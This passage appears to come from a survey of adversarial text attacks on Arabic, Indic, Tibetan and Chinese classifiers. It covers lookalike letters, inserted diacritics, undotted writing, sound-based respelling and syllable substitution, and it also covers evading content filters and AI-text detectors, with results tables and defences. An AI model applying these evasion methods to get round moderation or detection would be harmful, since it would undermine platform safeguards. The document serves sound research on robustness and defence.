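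Two years later, Alshemali and Kalita studied spelling changes in *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic*. They collected 13 groups of letters that non-native learners confuse, most of which differ only in their dots. Their black-box attack garbles each word in turn to measure how far the classifier's confidence falls, then changes one or two letters in the most important word. It rejects any change that produces a word found in either of two Arabic language collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,280 texts for each task.

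| Classifier | Texts | No attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Book reviews | 80.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| CNN | Book reviews | 82.0 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| BERT | News articles | 90.0 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| XLNet (a pretrained model like BERT) | News articles | 92.1 | 75.0 | 72.5 |

In one book review, the attack changed ممتع to مميع and the predicted rating fell from 3 to 1. The BiLSTM and CNN take whole words as input, so the change replaced the most important word with "unknown". Changing one letter in each of the five most important words lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy only to 48.4 per cent, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from the first word.

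The BERT result is harder to explain, because the news articles average 275 words and one misspelled word should rarely hide whether an article is about sport or finance. Alshemali and Kalita also did not test their altered texts on Arabic readers. They rely on research showing that people can read English words with jumbled letters, though slightly more slowly.

In a later comparison, *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, Laatyaoui and Saber (2026) found a much smaller effect. The lookalike swaps lowered the accuracy of a BERT book-review classifier from 74.1 to 69.8 per cent. They started from a BERT model made for English, which probably reads Arabic words almost letter by letter, so changing one letter leaves most of its input intact.

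Their own attack swaps letters that sound similar, such as س (*s*) and ص (a heavier *s*), or adds a silent alif to the end of a word that contains none of the letters it swaps. Changing one word lowered accuracy to 71.8 per cent, and changing five lowered it to 69.2 per cent.

Twenty native speakers looked at altered reviews for 15 seconds each. They detected 52 per cent of the lookalike changes and 44 per cent of the sound-based ones. The added alif was a weaker attack than the sound-alike replacements, but it went unnoticed in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the replacements.

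### Writing without dots

Around 2021, some Arabic speakers began using special keyboards and applications to post on social media without dots and so get past content filters. Early Arabic manuscripts also had no dots, and readers relied on memory and context. The undotted word ٮٮٮ could be بنت ("girl"), بيت ("house") or ثبت ("held firm"), but the rest of the sentence usually shows which word is meant. Rom and Bar (*Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, 2021) think that most native speakers can still follow such posts, though they did not test this.

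Researchers wrote a table that maps each Arabic character in Unicode to the undotted character most like it. Some letters become other ordinary letters. For example, ش (*sh*) without its dots becomes س (*s*), and ذ (*dh*) becomes د (*d*). Others become characters that modern Arabic does not use. The letters ب, ت, ث, ن and ي all turn into the same shape in the middle of a word.

Rom and Bar used ordinary text to fine-tune CAMeLBERT, a BERT model pretrained on classical, standard and dialectal Arabic, for two tasks, judging the sentiment of tweets and finding names of people, places and organisations. They then removed the dots from the test texts and tried three repairs that did not require retraining CAMeLBERT. The scores are F1.

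| Text and repair | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 70.6 | 81.4 |
| Undotted text, no repair | 44.9 | 9.2 |
| Undotted text, dots removed from the vocabulary | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Undotted text, undotted forms added to the vocabulary | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Undotted text, dots restored by a translation model | 68.3 | 68.0 |

The near-total failure on names occurs because the tokenizer outputs "unknown" for many undotted words, so the model often doesn't receive the name it has to recognise. Sentiment often depends on several words, some of which have no dots.

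The first repair removes the dots from all 30,000 entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. This makes 5,852 entries identical to others, so the model can no longer distinguish them. The second keeps the original entries and adds 17,280 undotted spellings, each pointing to the embedding of its dotted original. Both repairs have trouble with words such as نجار ("carpenter") and بحار ("seas"), which are identical without dots. A vocabulary can link the shared spelling to only one of them, regardless of context.

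For the third repair, Rom and Bar automatically removed the dots from 10 million tweets and trained a translation model to restore the originals. This model can use context to choose between "carpenter" and "seas". Of the three repairs, it gave the best result on sentiment and the worst on names. Rom and Bar suggest that a translation model sometimes writes a word that was not in the text, which does more harm when the task is to find exact names.

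Undotted posts are easy to detect because ordinary Arabic text rarely contains the special dotless characters. Moving or adding dots, as in مميع, doesn't introduce these characters, so it can't be detected this way. *Evading Detection or Triggering False Alarms?* reports that a program for altering dots lowered the accuracy of older sentiment classifiers and of open large language models such as Mistral in tests on Telegram messages and standard Arabic datasets.

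The first repair could also be a defence against this kind of change. If a platform removed the dots from every message and from the vocabulary, the writer's choice of dots would no longer matter. By Rom and Bar's figures, CAMeLBERT without retraining would lose about 6 points of F1 on sentiment and 8.5 on names, and this loss would affect unaltered messages too.

### The July 2026 evaluation

*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) is the broadest comparison of attacks on Arabic models. It uses six black-box attacks from an earlier Kuwait University project on spam, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Arabic Spam Classifiers*. The models labelled tweets in standard and dialectal Arabic as positive or negative, with about 14,700 tweets for training and 1,080 for testing.

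Three of the attacks change characters. One inserts diacritics, and another replaces letters with lookalikes that differ in their dots. The third, which the researchers call phonetic, imitates dialect spelling, such as هوا for هو ("he"). Two attacks change words, starting with those that contribute most to the prediction. One substitutes words that AraBERT predicts in context, and the other replaces conjunctions with near equivalents. The last attack uses a summarisation model to paraphrase the whole sentence.

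Of the five models, AraBERT was trained mainly on formal standard Arabic, while the training data for MARBERT and CAMeLBERT also included dialect. mBERT covers 104 languages, and XLM-T is a multilingual model trained on Twitter posts. The first row below gives accuracy before any attack, and the other rows give the percentage points lost.

| | AraBERT | MARBERT | CAMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T | Average |
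|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack (%) | 94 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 94 | 94 |
| Inserted diacritics | 92 | 5 | 80 | 42 | 29 | 50 |
| Lookalike letters | 94 | 13 | 78 | 39 | 21 | 49 |
| Dialect spelling | 3 | 2 | 31 | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| Predicted words | 13 | 39 | 24 | 39 | 44 | 32 |
| Conjunctions | 58 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 39 | 25 |
| Paraphrase | 80 | 85 | 73 | 59 | 83 | 76 |

Attacks using diacritics reduced AraBERT's accuracy to 2 per cent, and attacks using lookalike characters reduced it to 0. A classifier with two balanced classes would still be right about half the time if the damage were random, so the attack program must have chosen edits by their effect on the model's answers.

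Inserted diacritics reduced accuracy far more than dialect spelling did, although they changed less of the text, an average of about 20 per cent of the characters compared with 30 per cent. Familiarity probably explains much of the gap, since dialect spellings are common on social media and tweets with scattered vowel marks are rare. Alajmi and colleagues attribute mBERT's 22-point drop under dialect spelling to the lack of dialect in its training data. But AraBERT, which was also trained mostly on standard Arabic, lost only 3 points, and CAMeLBERT lost the most even though its training data included dialect.

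The large drops in accuracy after paraphrasing are weak evidence that the models are fragile. No human readers checked the labels, and the published example shortens "a friend is one who comforts you in times of hardship" to little more than "the friend in times of hardship", which removes the comfort that made the sentence positive. All five models received the same paraphrases, and their accuracy fell to between 11 and 28 per cent. If the paraphrases had only made the sentiment unclear, accuracy should have fallen to about 50 per cent. Either the rewriting often reversed the sentiment or the researchers kept mainly paraphrases that fooled a model.

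The conjunction attack has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its example replaces من ("who") with اللذي, a misspelling of الذي ("who"), so some of AraBERT's 58-point loss may come from spelling. Alajmi and colleagues report that *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) lowered AraBERT's accuracy by about 27 points by replacing important words with synonyms.

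Alajmi and colleagues then trained the models on attacked texts. Training took 25 to 40 per cent longer and lowered accuracy on clean tweets by 1 to 2 points. Averaged over the five models, accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 58 per cent for paraphrases and from 62 to 81 for predicted words, but only from 44 to 55 for diacritics and from 45 to 56 for lookalikes. AraBERT still labelled only 23 per cent of tweets correctly when the attack inserted diacritics.

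### Cleaning the text first

A much simpler defence against diacritics is to delete them. AraBERT comes with a preprocessing program that removes diacritics and tatweel by default. Inoue and colleagues list CAMeLBERT among the models whose standard pipelines also strip diacritics. After this step, كَتَبَ is كتب again, so the classifier gives the altered tweet the same label as the original.

AraBERT's fall from 94 to 2 per cent could not have happened if this program had processed the altered tweets. Alajmi and colleagues describe cleaning the tweets before the attack, when they contained no diacritics, but not afterwards. The 92-point loss highlighted in the paper's abstract therefore applies to a system that skips a step AraBERT's developers made the default. It is little evidence of how a deployed classifier that includes the step would perform. The same is true of most of CAMeLBERT's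 80-point loss.

Lookalike letters are a more serious problem for AraBERT because its preprocessing doesn't change dots. The preprocessing also leaves most dialect spelling unchanged. Once a platform strips diacritics, the small losses caused by هوا and similar spellings matter more than the large losses caused by vowel marks. Tatweel should be as easy to remove as diacritics, and neither Alajmi and colleagues nor Alshemali and Kalita used it in their attacks.

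Many Arabic programs also unify letter forms, writing أ, إ and آ as ا, ى as ي, and ة as ه. AraBERT's preprocessing program has no setting for this, but some other published Arabic tokenizers do it automatically. Alshemali and Kalita describe no such step before their measurements. Unifying letter forms would have undone only a few swaps in their 13 groups, such as ه for ة, because most groups depend on dots. Laatyaoui and Saber's added alif would also remain after this step.

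Unifying letters helps only if the developer also does it in training. In *Aladdin Genies*, a set of course slides that was not peer reviewed, Alshahrani and Alshahrani used the cleaning steps as an attack on six existing classifiers, with 250 texts from each dataset. Replacing ة with ه changed the answers of the three sentiment classifiers on about 6 per cent of texts, and those of the three dialect classifiers on 43 to 65 per cent. Informal spelling is a clue to where a writer comes from, which makes it a useful feature for a dialect classifier.

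Deleting diacritics and unifying the forms of alif each fooled all four CAMeLBERT classifiers on some texts, but neither ever fooled the two MARBERT classifiers. A common option in BERT tokenizers would explain this, because it splits letters into a base and attached marks, as Unicode allows for أ, and then deletes every mark, including diacritics and the hamza. Inserted diacritics also caused MARBERT only a small loss in the July 2026 tests, which supports this explanation, although a tokenizer that deleted every mark should have reduced the loss to zero.

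Stripping the marks also discards information. Without them, كتب is ambiguous again, and *kātib* ("writer") looks the same as *kātaba* ("he corresponded"). *The Impact of Arabic Diacritization on Word Embeddings* reports that embeddings trained on marked text captured grammar and meaning better than those trained on unmarked text. Inoue and colleagues found that large language models often did better when the natural marks were kept. Stripping loses little in news, where about one word in 75 carries a mark, but more in poetry, religious texts and children's books.

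Unifying letters can merge words that a moderator needs to tell apart. For example, it turns كرة ("ball") into كره ("hatred"), so a filter for hostile posts would need the rest of the sentence to recognise that a post is about football.

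## Vowel signs and joined consonants in Indic scripts and Tibetan

Vowel signs are a compulsory part of Hindi spelling, so an attacker who changes one often writes a different word. A defender can't simply delete them all, because a Hindi tweet would lose much of its meaning. By contrast, a program can delete the short-vowel marks from an Arabic tweet and leave ordinary Arabic.

### One code point and the shape of a syllable

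In Devanagari, the consonant क on its own is *ka*. Adding the sign ि gives कि (*ki*), which means "that" in sentences such as "she said that the shop was closed". Adding ी instead gives की (*kī*), which means "of" before a feminine noun. The two words differ in one code point and in vowel length. Hindi writers often mix them up, and a program that checks each word against a dictionary accepts both.

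Consonants joined by the virama are even more sensitive to small edits. The conjunct क्ष (*kṣa*) looks like a single letter, but a computer stores it as क, virama, ष. Deleting the virama splits it into two full letters, कष, and adds a vowel between the consonants, so कक्षा (*kakṣā*, "class") becomes ककषा (*kakaṣā*).

Deleting the virama can also move a vowel sign. The sign ि is stored after its consonant but appears to the left of it on the screen, or to the left of the whole conjunct if the consonant is part of one. In शक्ति (*śakti*, "power"), it appears before the conjunct क्त. Without the virama, the word becomes शकति. The conjunct separates into क and त, and ि moves from the left of क to its right. In the English word "power", deleting a letter doesn't change how the other four look.

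Random edits like those used on English text often produce text that no Hindi writer would type. Deleting the first consonant of चीनी ("sugar"), for example, leaves a vowel sign with nothing to attach to, and many fonts then draw a dotted circle in place of the consonant. The perturbation rate also depends on whether it is measured in code points or visible groups. कक्षा has five code points, but a reader sees two groups, क and क्षा. Deleting the virama changes 20 per cent of the code points and half of the visible groups.

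### Replacing letters by sound and by shape

*Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) tests attacks on classifiers in 12 Indian languages written in nine scripts. The attacks use changes that resemble the mistakes of learners, speech recognition software and text scanners, rather than random edits.

| Basis | Change | Devanagari example |
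|---|---|---|
| Sound | Exchange a short vowel and its long counterpart | कि and की |
| Sound | Exchange consonants formed at the same place in the mouth | क (*ka*), ख (*kha*), ग (*ga*), घ (*gha*) |
| Sound | Exchange sibilants | श (*śa*), ष (*ṣa*), स (*sa*) |
| Shape | Use a lookalike from the same script | ब (*ba*) and व (*va*) |
| Shape | Swap the consonants in a conjunct | क्त (*kta*) and त्क (*tka*) |

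Linguists helped to draw up the sound lists for Devanagari, and a program converted them to the other scripts. An expert collected the lookalikes for each script separately, and linguists reviewed them. Each lookalike comes from the same script as the character it replaces, unlike in attacks that use Latin lookalikes or invisible joiners. Some are digits, such as the Gujarati ૨ ("2"), which closely resembles the letter ર (*ra*). In one example, replacing the letter with the digit in the word for "warm" made a model decide that a sentence no longer matched its paraphrase. NFKC does not undo this swap.

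Like Argot's black-box search, this one changes the most important words first, but it scores them differently. It hides each word in turn and, if this changes the label, adds the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in the old one's. For example, if hiding बेकार ("useless") lowers "negative" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises "positive" from 0.1 to 0.7, the word scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The search then goes through the words from highest score to lowest, replacing one character per word. It includes grammatical words such as की because Ghosh and colleagues had no reliable lists of such words for all the languages and found that these words often affected the prediction.

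The researchers tested four models. IndicBERTv2 and MuRIL were built for Indian languages, while XLM-R and mBERT cover many languages worldwide. The three tasks were judging sentiment, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for sentiment, and for inference when the first sentence was changed. "Random" means replacing a consonant with any other consonant, or a vowel with any other vowel.

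| Model | Sentiment, no attack | Sound | Shape | Random | Inference, no attack | Sound | Shape | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 93.7 | 27.6 | 46.2 | 19.4 | 71.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 | 21.4 |
| MuRIL | 85.5 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 10.1 | 72.5 | 29.6 | 31.8 | 18.8 |
| XLM-R | 81.4 | 23.7 | 37.3 | 17.6 | 69.5 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 20.3 |
| mBERT | 63.6 | 15.0 | 20.8 | 8.2 | 56.1 | 19.2 | 22.0 | 12.8 |

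On sentiment, the sound and shape attacks altered 7 to 18 per cent of the words on average. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models that were more accurate before the attack generally resisted it better. This advantage largely disappears when the success rate counts only texts that the model had labelled correctly. By that measure, the sound-based attack on sentiment succeeded on 71 per cent of texts against both IndicBERTv2 and XLM-R, 76 per cent against mBERT and 78 per cent against MuRIL.

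The ranking of the attacks partly reflects how many candidate replacements each had. In Hindi sentiment, words had an average of 3.8 random candidates, 2.7 based on sound and 1.1 based on shape. Lookalikes still lowered IndicBERTv2's accuracy from 95.7 to 34.3 per cent, close to the 29.0 per cent reached with sound-based replacements, which had more than twice as many candidates.

The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because many of the models' original correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Before any attack, the models were right on only 56 to 61 per cent of pairs, and the question has just two possible answers. Accuracy fell to between 11 and 36 per cent when the sound and shape attacks changed the first sentence.

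mBERT's averages also leave out one language. Its tokenizer outputs "unknown" for Odia script, so the researchers report no Odia results for this model. Had they included them, mBERT might have looked almost impossible to fool in Odia, since changing one unreadable letter to another would usually leave its input the same. A comparison of attack success rates can thus reward a model for being unable to read.

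### Results by language

The next table gives IndicBERTv2's sentiment accuracy for nine of the 12 languages. Word length is the average number of characters.

| Language | Script | No attack (%) | Sound (%) | Shape (%) | Word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | 95.7 | 29.0 | 34.3 | 4.2 |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 94.7 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 5.6 |
| Bodo | Devanagari | 85.9 | 13.8 | 30.1 | 5.8 |
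| Bengali | Bengali-Assamese | 95.5 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 5.2 |
| Odia | Odia | 93.2 | 25.9 | 46.3 | 5.4 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 94.8 | 27.9 | 51.7 | 6.9 |
| Kannada | Kannada | 93.8 | 31.8 | 62.3 | 7.7 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 94.8 | 33.4 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Malayalam | Malayalam | 93.9 | 34.8 | 59.5 | 8.7 |

Hindi, Marathi and Bodo share a script, but after the sound-based attack, accuracy in Bodo was less than half that in the other two. Script alone therefore does not determine how robust a model is. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little Bodo in training. Their finding that Sino-Tibetan languages are the least robust is based on Bodo alone, which appeared only in the sentiment task.

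They find the Dravidian languages (Telugu, Kannada, Tamil and Malayalam) the most robust, and suggest that a single changed character matters less in a long word. This explanation fits the results of the shape-based attack well, but under the sound-based attack these languages have a much smaller advantage, and Telugu did slightly worse than Hindi.

The effect of each sound change depends on the letters available. In Hindi, accuracy fell to 37.6 per cent when the attack could exchange only consonants, to 48.6 per cent when it could change only vowel length, and to 86.5 per cent when it could exchange only sibilants. In Tamil, consonant changes lowered accuracy only from 94.8 to 92.2 per cent, while vowel changes lowered it to 34.6 per cent. Tamil script has one letter, க, where Devanagari has क, ख, ग and घ, so the converted list contained few consonants to exchange. Ghosh and colleagues name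 Tamil as the exception to the rule that consonant changes do more damage, but in their figures vowel changes also do more damage in Bodo and Malayalam.

Three native speakers per language labelled 50 sentences in Hindi and 50 in Bengali to check whether the altered texts kept their meaning. The table gives the accuracy of the majority label in per cent.

| Change | Hindi, original | Hindi, altered | Bengali, original | Bengali, altered |
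|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 94 | 90 | 91 | 82 |
| Shape | 98 | 86 | 94 | 80 |
| Random | 94 | 86 | 98 | 68 |

People lost far less accuracy than the models. But the annotators judged the sound-based changes from audio recordings, so the test measures whether a listener can understand the altered sentence. A reader sees every misspelling and may find the text harder to understand, or at least notice that something is wrong.

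All four models belong to the BERT generation, and Ghosh and colleagues leave text-generating models to future work. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) partly fills this gap by testing three families of large language models on typing errors. English had among the smallest relative losses in performance, and losses in German and French were also small. Losses tended to be larger in Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Russian. Russian has plenty of training text, which suggests that the amount of data is not the only cause. The study did not search for the most damaging errors.

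### Misspelled Hindi and detectors of AI-written text

Someone can also misspell AI-written Hindi to pass it off as their own. *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) presents SHAKTI, a benchmark for programs that tell AI-written Hindi from human writing. The benchmark contains about a million texts, including news, essays, encyclopaedia articles and answers to questions. Of these, 419,500 are AI-written and altered in one of five ways.

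Their detector, TRIDENT, translates a Hindi text into English and back with a language model, then compares the result with the original. They expect AI-written text to change less, because the translator tends to write in a similar style. TRIDENT turns each version into a vector and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The simplest variant labels a text AI-written if the cosine is at least 0.875.

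On unaltered SHAKTI texts, TRIDENT's three variants were right 84 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of text. Misspellings, which included inserted, deleted, replaced and transposed characters, reduced accuracy more than any other alteration, to between 45 and 52 per cent, about the same as random guessing. The simplest variant was right on 80 per cent of texts with lookalike characters, 76 per cent with irregular spaces, 72 per cent with synonyms and 88 per cent of rewritten texts.

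The design of the detector probably explains much of this. If the translator corrects a misspelling on the way through English, the returned text no longer matches the altered one, so the similarity falls below the threshold and the AI-written text passes as human. A classifier that reads the text directly would not have this weakness, so the result does not show how badly misspellings affect Hindi classifiers in general.

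Agrahari and colleagues trace some of TRIDENT's errors to single marks. In their example, a sentence about the government issuing new policies has की where they expect कीं, with an extra dot for the plural. (Standard Hindi would put the dot on the following verb, हैं.) They say such slips make TRIDENT label human writing as AI-written, but by their own rule, a lower similarity makes the label "human" more likely.

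*IndicDetect* (2026), a benchmark for the same task in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, uses seven kinds of attack but leaves out adaptive ones.

### Tibetan syllables and their lookalikes

Tibetan script has 30 consonants and four vowel signs. Consonants can stack, as in བཀྲ་ཤིས (*bkra shis*, pronounced roughly "tashi", "good fortune"), where the *r* is written below the *k*. Unicode gives these lower consonants their own code points, so the stack needs no virama. A dot called the tsheg marks the end of each syllable. This makes syllables easy for a program to find, but the script usually doesn't distinguish word boundaries from syllable boundaries.

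Cao and colleagues designed TSAttacker around this unit. It replaces whole syllables with others that occur in similar contexts. They used vectors for 7,652 syllables, trained on encyclopaedia and web text, and allowed any substitute whose vector was within 45 degrees of the original's. The method is closer to synonym replacement than to misspelling, but syllables with similar contexts can have opposite meanings.

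For each position *i*, TSAttacker finds the substitute that lowers the classifier's confidence most and calls the fall ΔP*_i. It also replaces the syllable with "unknown" and records that fall as S_i. The score that decides the order of replacement is

H_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_j e^(S_j) × ΔP*_i

Suppose a text has three syllables with S values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the best substitutes for the first two lower the confidence by 0.25 and 0.30. Their scores are 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11 and 0.29 × 0.30 = 0.09. The attack therefore changes the first syllable before the second, although the second has the more damaging substitute. It continues until the label changes.

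Cao and colleagues attacked two sizes of CINO, a model for Chinese minority languages, each fine-tuned to classify news titles, news articles and sentiment. They report success rates of 64 to 76 per cent across the six classifiers. On sentiment, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 74.3 to 51.9 per cent, a net loss of 30 per cent of its correct answers, but the reported success rate is 63.8 per cent. Both figures could be right if the success rate counts every changed label, including those the model had already got wrong, because with only two labels, changing a wrong answer makes it right. In that case, for every 1,000 texts, the attack made about 431 of the 743 correct answers wrong and about 207 of the 257 wrong answers right, so its success rate on correctly classified texts was 58 per cent.

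They judged the quality of the altered texts by the number of changed syllables, about two in a news title of 16, and did not ask readers. A later attack by many of the same researchers, Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024), in *TSCheater*, chooses substitutes by appearance. A program drew 18,833 syllables as white text on a black background and compared every pair of pictures. After subtracting the average brightness from each picture, it calculated

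R = Σ T′I′ / √(Σ T′² × Σ I′²)

T′ and I′ are the adjusted brightness values of the two pictures at the same pixel, and identical pictures score 1. TSCheater allows substitutes that score above 0.8. For a word of several syllables, the product of the scores must exceed 0.8, so 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 passes and 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 fails. TSCheater orders replacements using TSAttacker's formula.

The researchers argue that syllables that look alike also tend to have similar meanings, but པར (*par*, "photograph") and བར (*bar*, "between") have unrelated meanings and differ only in whether the first letter is closed at the top. The pictures also align each syllable at the left edge, so an extra letter at the start shifts the rest and lowers the similarity score, even if a reader would still find the syllables similar.

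The tests used eight classifiers, made by fine-tuning Tibetan-BERT and three sizes of CINO separately on news titles and on sentiment. The table compares TSCheater with TSAttacker and with TSTricker, an earlier attack that takes its substitutes from language models. Each range covers the four models for one task. The last column counts the altered texts from both tasks that people accepted.

| Attack | Accuracy lost, titles (points) | Accuracy lost, sentiment (points) | Letters changed per title | Texts accepted |
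|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 34–36 | 16–27 | 5.1–5.6 | 167 |
| TSTricker, syllables | 51–57 | 31–51 | 4.1–5.9 | 29 |
| TSTricker, words | 51–56 | 29–51 | 10.2–13.0 | 20 |
| TSCheater, syllables | 47–57 | 28–44 | 1.7–2.9 | 162 |
| TSCheater, words | 50–57 | 28–45 | 3.2–4.1 | 215 |

Cao and colleagues say that TSCheater is more effective than the earlier methods, but on the sentiment task TSTricker lowered accuracy more for all four models. TSCheater's clearer advantage is that it changes fewer letters. In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), three annotators compared each altered text with its original, and a text was accepted only if all three scored it 4 or 5 out of 5.

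Annotators accepted far more texts from TSCheater than from TSTricker. But TSCheater's syllable version alone produced slightly fewer accepted texts than TSAttacker, so TSCheater's lead over TSAttacker comes from adding the word version. Because these totals are counts, they don't show what share of each attack's output the annotators rejected.

The accepted texts form a benchmark called AdvTS. Because they were made to fool Tibetan-BERT, another model's score on them measures only how well the attacks transfer. Cao and colleagues expect TSCheater to work for Devanagari too, but they tested it only on Tibetan.

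### Defences without test results

Ghosh and colleagues tested no defence, and neither did the studies that introduced TSAttacker and TSCheater. Agrahari and colleagues used Unicode normalization to remove formatting differences when cleaning their data, but did not test it as a defence. The measures below are therefore possible defences that these studies did not test on attacked Indic or Tibetan text.

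Normalization can unify two encodings of the nukta, a dot below a letter that marks sounds such as *z*. A computer may store ज़ (*za*) as one code point or as ज (*ja*) followed by the dot. NFC and NFKC both produce the two-part form, although NFC usually joins parts. Neither restores a dot that a writer has left out, as many Hindi writers do when they write बाजार for बाज़ार ("market"). Removing every dot would solve that problem, but it would also make राज़ (*rāz*, "secret") identical to राज (*rāj*, "rule"). It would undo few of the lookalike changes, since the dot distinguishes letters in only two of the 17 Devanagari groups on Ghosh and colleagues' list.

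Normalization leaves some other identical-looking sequences distinct. A writer can type आ (*ā*) as a single letter or as अ followed by the sign ा. The two look the same in many fonts, but Unicode does not treat them as equivalent, so a platform would need its own rule to merge them.

Some BERT tokenizers have an option that deletes attached marks. It appears to protect MARBERT against Arabic diacritics, but it would damage Hindi text. It deletes the virama, the nukta and some vowel signs, including ु, but keeps others, including ि and ी. It would therefore change कुल (*kul*, "total") to कल (*kal*, "yesterday" or "tomorrow"), but it would not reverse an attack that replaced कि with की.

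A spelling corrector could restore कक्षा from ककषा, which is not a word. Since की is a valid word, the corrector would have to use the rest of the sentence to correct it, as Chinese correctors do with homophones. Ghosh and colleagues' lists could supply training pairs for such a corrector, though a fair test would need misspellings that are not in the lists.

Training on altered text is the easiest of these ideas to test in Hindi, because SHAKTI already contains the examples needed. Agrahari and colleagues tested misspellings on detectors they had trained only on clean text.

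For Tibetan, the TSAttacker paper recommends collecting more training text and adding a defence after training, but it tests neither. Tibetan has strict rules for building syllables, so a program could flag impossible ones. However, it would catch few of TSAttacker's substitutes, which come from a cleaned list of syllables found in real text. For example, it would accept བར in place of པར.

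## Which findings from English carry over to other scripts

Attacks on Chinese, Arabic and Indic text mostly reuse the search method researchers developed for English, which changes the most influential words first, but the edits transfer less easily. The next table applies five kinds of edit to words in five writing systems. In cells without a note, readers can usually recover the original word when they see the edited one in a sentence. Researchers have tested only some of these examples on readers, so the notes partly rely on each script's spelling rules.

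| Edit | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | "foolish" becomes "f oolish" | 赌博 ("gambling") becomes 赌&博 | 쓰레기 ("rubbish") becomes 쓰@레기 | جميل ("beautiful") becomes جمـــيل | बेकार ("useless") becomes बे.कार |
| Delete | "folish" | 不好 ("bad") becomes 好 ("good"): meaning reversed | 감사 ("thanks") becomes ㄱㅅ: clear only to readers who know the abbreviation | جميلة ("beautiful", feminine) becomes جميل: a grammatical error | कुल ("total") becomes कल ("yesterday"): meaning changed |
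| Swap neighbours | "fooilsh" | 难吃 ("bad-tasting") becomes 吃难 | 외국여행 ("trip abroad") becomes 외여국행 | كتب ("he wrote") becomes كبت ("he suppressed"): meaning changed | शक्ति ("power") becomes शत्कि |
| Use a lookalike | "fo0lish" | 赌博 becomes 堵博 | 귀엽다 ("cute") becomes 커엽다 | ممتع ("interesting") becomes مميع | बेकार becomes वेकार |
| Respell by sound | "phone" becomes "fone" | 难吃 becomes 南吃 | 들어봐 ("listen") becomes 드러봐 | هو ("he") becomes هوا | कि ("that") becomes की ("of"): clear only from context |

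Insertion is the safest edit because it leaves every original letter in place. Deletion transfers worst from English. Deleting a letter from "foolish" removes one of seven, but deleting 不 ("not") from 不好 removes half its characters and the negation. The Hindi word कुल becomes another common word when it loses only the small sign below its first letter. Swapping letters is risky in Arabic because most words are built on a root of three consonants, and reordering them often forms a different root.

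Argot keeps only two of TEXTBUGGER's five edits, shuffling characters and substituting synonyms. A third arguably carries over too, since Zhang and colleagues compare splitting a Chinese character to inserting a space into an English word. They treat Chinese lookalikes as a new edit because English has so few. By their count, TEXTBUGGER uses only three pairs (1 and l, 0 and o, and @ and a).

Zhang and colleagues also expect Argot's edits to work in Korean and Japanese because, they say, these languages share properties such as hieroglyphic writing. Japanese does use Chinese characters, but Korean blocks spell out sounds. A respelling such as 드러봐 follows a Korean pronunciation rule that an attack designed for Chinese would not include.

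### English attacks on Chinese classifiers

*Expanding Scope* tests most directly whether English attacks work in another script. Liu, Cai and Qi took word-replacement attacks designed for English and replaced each English component with a Chinese one. Jieba first segments the text into words, so that the attack does not replace a fragment of a longer word. The program then ranks the words much as Argot does, but it replaces each word with "unknown" instead of deleting it.

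The substitutes come from four sources. Two have precedents in English attacks: synonyms from HowNet, a database that describes Chinese words by their smallest units of meaning, and words that the language model XLM-RoBERTa predicts in context. Homophones and characters that share a component with the original are specific to Chinese. A combined attack tries all four sources on each word.

Three constraints protect the meaning. The attack may not change words such as "but" and "I", it may not change the same word twice, and the original and altered texts must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 when encoded by a multilingual sentence encoder.

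Liu, Cai and Qi attacked a BERT model that classifies shopping reviews and a RoBERTa model that classifies news by topic, though they call it an entailment model. Both models were about 90 per cent accurate. For each attack, the researchers drew 500 texts and skipped those the model already misclassified. Four volunteers scored 30 altered texts per attack from 1 to 5 for fluency and for whether the original label still fitted.

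| Substitutes | Reviews: success (%) | Success without the similarity limit (%) | Label still fits | Fluency | News: success (%) | Label still fits | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 56.5 | 81.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 75.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Predicted words | 48.0 | 53.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 75.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Homophones | 49.6 | 74.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 86.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Shared components | 31.0 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 59.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
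| All four combined | 87.5 | 96.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 98.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The English method clearly works in Chinese, but the combined attack's 87.5 per cent comes with texts that readers scored near the middle of the scale. On reviews, HowNet synonyms were the most successful single substitution but read worst, while homophones read best. Liu, Cai and Qi explain that the model handles common synonyms well, so the synonyms that succeed tend to be far-fetched. In a complaint about shabby packaging, the attack replaced 失望 ("disappointing") with 万念俱灰, an idiom for utter despair, and the label changed to "positive".

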